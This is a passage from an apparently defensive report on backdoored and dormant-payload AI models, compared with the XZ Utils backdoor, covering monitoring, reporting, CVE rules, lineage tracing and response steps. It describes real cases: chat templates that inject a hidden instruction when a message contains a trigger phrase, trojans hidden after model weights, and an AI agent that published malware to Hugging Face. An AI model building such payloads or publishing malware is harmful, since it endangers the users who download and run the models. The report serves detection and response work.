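A hospital could keep a simple log of brand names or links that nobody asked for, refusals of ordinary requests, sudden changes of language, and attempts by an AI agent to contact addresses it doesn't need for its task. Each entry should include the question, the full answer, the settings and the hash of the model file. Without these details, an investigator may not be able to reproduce the problem.

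Ordinary use produces far more answers than an audit does. If staff ask 2,000 questions a day, a brand name that appears in 0.1% of answers will turn up about 60 times in a 30-day month. An auditor who asks 1,500 questions has a 22% chance of never seeing it. But 60 unusual answers spread across a hospital over a month are easy to overlook, so a program should count them.

Some changes will have innocent causes. For example, refusals might rise because staff have started asking about a new subject. Asking the model the same set of questions every week helps to separate a change in the model from a change in what its users ask. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the weekly questions can also show that the supplier has replaced it without announcing it.

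People are also more likely to excuse a strange answer than a slow login. Language models make mistakes and vary their wording anyway, so people can nearly always find an ordinary explanation. If the payload needs a rare keyword, staff may never type it, and the log will stay empty until the attacker uses it.

### What made the XZ discovery possible

Freund was curious enough to investigate a small oddity. Many people who use AI models are just as curious, but not all of them have the resources he had.

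| What Freund had | Model with downloadable weights | Model available only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Source code in which to trace the fault | Weights that anyone can copy but nobody can fully read | Neither code nor weights |
| A clean version for comparison | Sometimes, if the publisher names the model it started from | Only if the company still offers an older version |
| Precise, repeatable measurements | Every internal value, on the user's own machine | The answers, and sometimes the probability of each word |
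| Somewhere to report besides the author | The site that hosts the model | Mainly the company itself |

The last row mattered a great deal for XZ. Freund first wrote privately to Debian's security team, because he thought the fault was Debian's. Once he realised that the XZ project itself was compromised, he contacted a private list for the security teams of Linux distributions. He deliberately did not report the problem to the project, because the attacker might have seen the report. One of the distributions alerted CISA, and Red Hat assigned the flaw the number CVE-2024-3094 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. Before Freund published, Florian Weimer isolated the malicious code and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to check whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable.

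A customer of an AI service has fewer options. Under its November 2025 policy, OpenAI assigns CVE numbers mainly to flaws in software it distributes, and generally not to faults on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also asks anyone who reports a vulnerability to keep the details private while it works on a fix. This is normal practice in software security, but it leaves the investigation to the supplier.

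A model offered as a service is much easier to recall, though, because the company can replace it for every customer at once and no copies remain on customers' machines.

### The XZ recall and the copies that survived

The official response to XZ was fast. On the day of Freund's message, CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library* (2024) advised people to go back to an uncompromised version such as 5.4.6, look for malicious activity and report what they found. CERT-EU (2024), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, issued a warning the next day that listed the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

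Choosing a version to go back to was harder than it sounded. On the mailing list where Freund had published his findings, someone asked whether any release before 5.6.0 would be safe. Anthony Liguori replied that he wouldn't trust even the older archives, because the attacker could have altered them. His concern was reasonable, since Tan had also made and signed 5.4.6, the version that CISA recommended. Collin later reviewed that version and found nothing malicious, but CISA had issued its advice before he did so.

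The response also hindered Collin, the person best placed to help, because GitHub suspended his account along with Tan's. Collin, writing as Larhzu, noted that GitHub reinstated his account on 2 April and that the repositories were available there again on 9 April. He still had copies on his own server. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the disclosure.

More than a year later, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. Docker Hub is a public site for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Other people had built images on top of these 12, and Binarly found 24 that had inherited the backdoor. Four of the 24 were the latest version available, so someone who wanted an up-to-date image would have downloaded a backdoored one.

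The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index showing which images are built on a given base image. Binarly searched a hand-made list of likely repositories, looked only at Debian-based images and checked only one generation of derived images.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but the maintainers left them up because the images were outdated, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The practical risk is small, as Binarly accepts, because an attacker would need the private key and network access to a container running the login server. Still, the images stayed up even though the XZ Utils backdoor was one of the most widely publicised in the history of open-source software, and a dormant payload in a little-known model would get far less attention.

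### Reporting and removing a model

Hugging Face lets users report a repository in a public discussion attached to it, so the publisher can read the report as soon as the site's staff can. Reports can also be wrong. In a thread titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte file as a threat and apologised after learning that it was a documented demonstration of a bug.

*Malware Scanning* describes how Hugging Face also runs every file through a virus scanner whenever someone changes a repository. If the scanner finds a problem, the site warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove the file, but that advice is little help if the owner put the file there on purpose.

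More specialised scanners look for code that runs when a model loads. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that scans up to April 2025 found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some harmless models are marked as dangerous and some malicious ones are not. None of these scans test how a model will behave after an update.

Recent cases show how quickly a site can act and how much can happen before it does. In May 2026, someone published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with code that stole passwords and other data. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 within 18 hours, although someone had probably inflated the number to make the repository look popular. In November,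 Hugging Face disabled 13 malicious repositories on the day an AI agent published the first of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

Another case that month more closely resembled a dormant payload. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes five repositories, discovered by researchers at Malspark, that had been downloaded 2,428 times. In three of them, the chat template added a hidden instruction whenever the user's latest message contained "What is". The other two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the usual programs never read. Their publisher uploaded them with a harmless template and added the malicious one days later. The first version already contained the trojan, but anyone who tested it would have found a normal chat model.

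Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. That same day, KIberblick found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another site that distributes models. The hashes matched, but quantizing the model again would have changed the copy's hash. KIberblick also reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a one-billion-weight model at 16 bits.

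All these cases involved ordinary malicious code, which someone reporting it can point to. To confirm an update-activated backdoor, Hugging Face's staff would have to fine-tune and test both the model and a control. They have also been less consistent in removing models whose behaviour is the problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed.

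### Whether a bad model can get a CVE number

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw, so companies can search their systems for it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) allow a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. The organisations that assign numbers can't refuse one merely because the product uses AI, and they should assign one if they are still unsure after a reasonable effort. The rules exclude flaws that people build deliberately for teaching or research, so the models in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments wouldn't qualify.

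In practice, the people who run the CVE system tend to attribute problems to the applications that use models. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide to AI products whose writers stressed that most problems arise there, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that weaknesses such as jailbreaks affect all models, so a CVE number for one model would give its users no useful information. It makes one exception, for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because the bad weights are a specific file that people can track.

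The exception is sound, and it covers the models that concern an auditor here. But no case is publicly known outside research, so there is no precedent. Under the CVE rules, products that share the same flawed code get a single number. Similarly, one number could cover a compromised model and every model built from it, but somebody would still have to identify those models.

### Tracing a withdrawn model's descendants

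*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers trained, quantized or merged another model's weights. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models in the family of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some were merged from several parents. The model with the most connections was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a later version trained to follow instructions. A payload in a popular descendant could therefore spread widely even if the original model were clean.

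Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but publishers can leave it empty, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million repositories on the site and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Publishers often name the parent elsewhere in the model's description. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that only collected model names from these descriptions found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 parent-descendant pairs. Someone deliberately spreading a bad model would presumably leave the name out.

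The weights themselves are harder to disguise. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares models by a fingerprint calculated from their weights. The score for a shared origin stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, the removal (pruning) of 10% to 30% of the weights, merging, and training on another model's answers. This score alone is not specific enough for a recall, because if an attacker had started from a Llama model, thousands of legitimate Llama descendants would share the same origin. The paper's second, finer measure could help to tell them apart, but it fell after 4-bit quantization and heavier pruning.

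*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to establish which model came from which without reading their weights. After fine-tuning, a model predicts its training text better, and its descendants inherit some of this improvement. The researchers measured how well each model predicted various texts and used the results to rebuild 25 family trees, identifying the right parent 74% of the time. That figure depended on having the actual fine-tuning examples, which an outside investigator usually won't have.

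Even then, about one answer in four was wrong, so these methods are better for listing models to test than for deciding which ones to withdraw. *modelDNA* is designed on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed relative. In a recall, however, a few unnecessary tests do less harm than a missed copy, as long as nobody publishes the list as proof of guilt.

Each model fine-tuned from a bad parent needs its own test, because two such models can behave quite differently. Whether Gloaguen and colleagues' advertising payload became active depended on the fine-tuning data. It is unclear whether a second update could still activate the payload in a model where the first did not.

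Repairing a descendant is also more work than repairing a program. Most users of XZ only had to install a clean version of the library. The owner of a fine-tuned model can't swap out the original model inside it, and has to repeat the fine-tuning on a clean one. That is possible only if the owner kept the data and settings.

### What to do about a suspect update

A team that suspects an updated model should take these steps in order, but warn its own users immediately if the model could be doing harm.

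1. **Preserve the files.** The team stops using the model but deletes nothing. It saves the updated weights, the template, the settings, the training data and the logs, as well as the original download, which the hosting site may soon remove. It records a hash of each file.
2. **Roll back.** The team returns to an earlier model that an auditor has tested, preferably one from a different publisher. The suspect model's own earlier version may behave well, but only because nobody has updated it. If the model could run commands or reach passwords, the team also disconnects the machine and changes the passwords from a clean one.
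3. **Repeat the update on a control model.** The team uses the same data and settings, then asks both models the questions that produced the symptom. If the control misbehaves too, the data are probably to blame. If only the suspect does, the team runs the update on the suspect's original version again to see whether the symptom returns.
4. **Notify others.** The team sends the hashes and the steps for reproducing the problem to the hosting sites and to the makers of any known descendants. It describes what the model did and leaves open who was responsible, since the publisher may have received the payload from someone else. It shares any trigger phrase only in private at first. Publishing the details of XZ let nobody else in, because the backdoor needed the attacker's private key, but anyone who reads a model's trigger phrase can use it.
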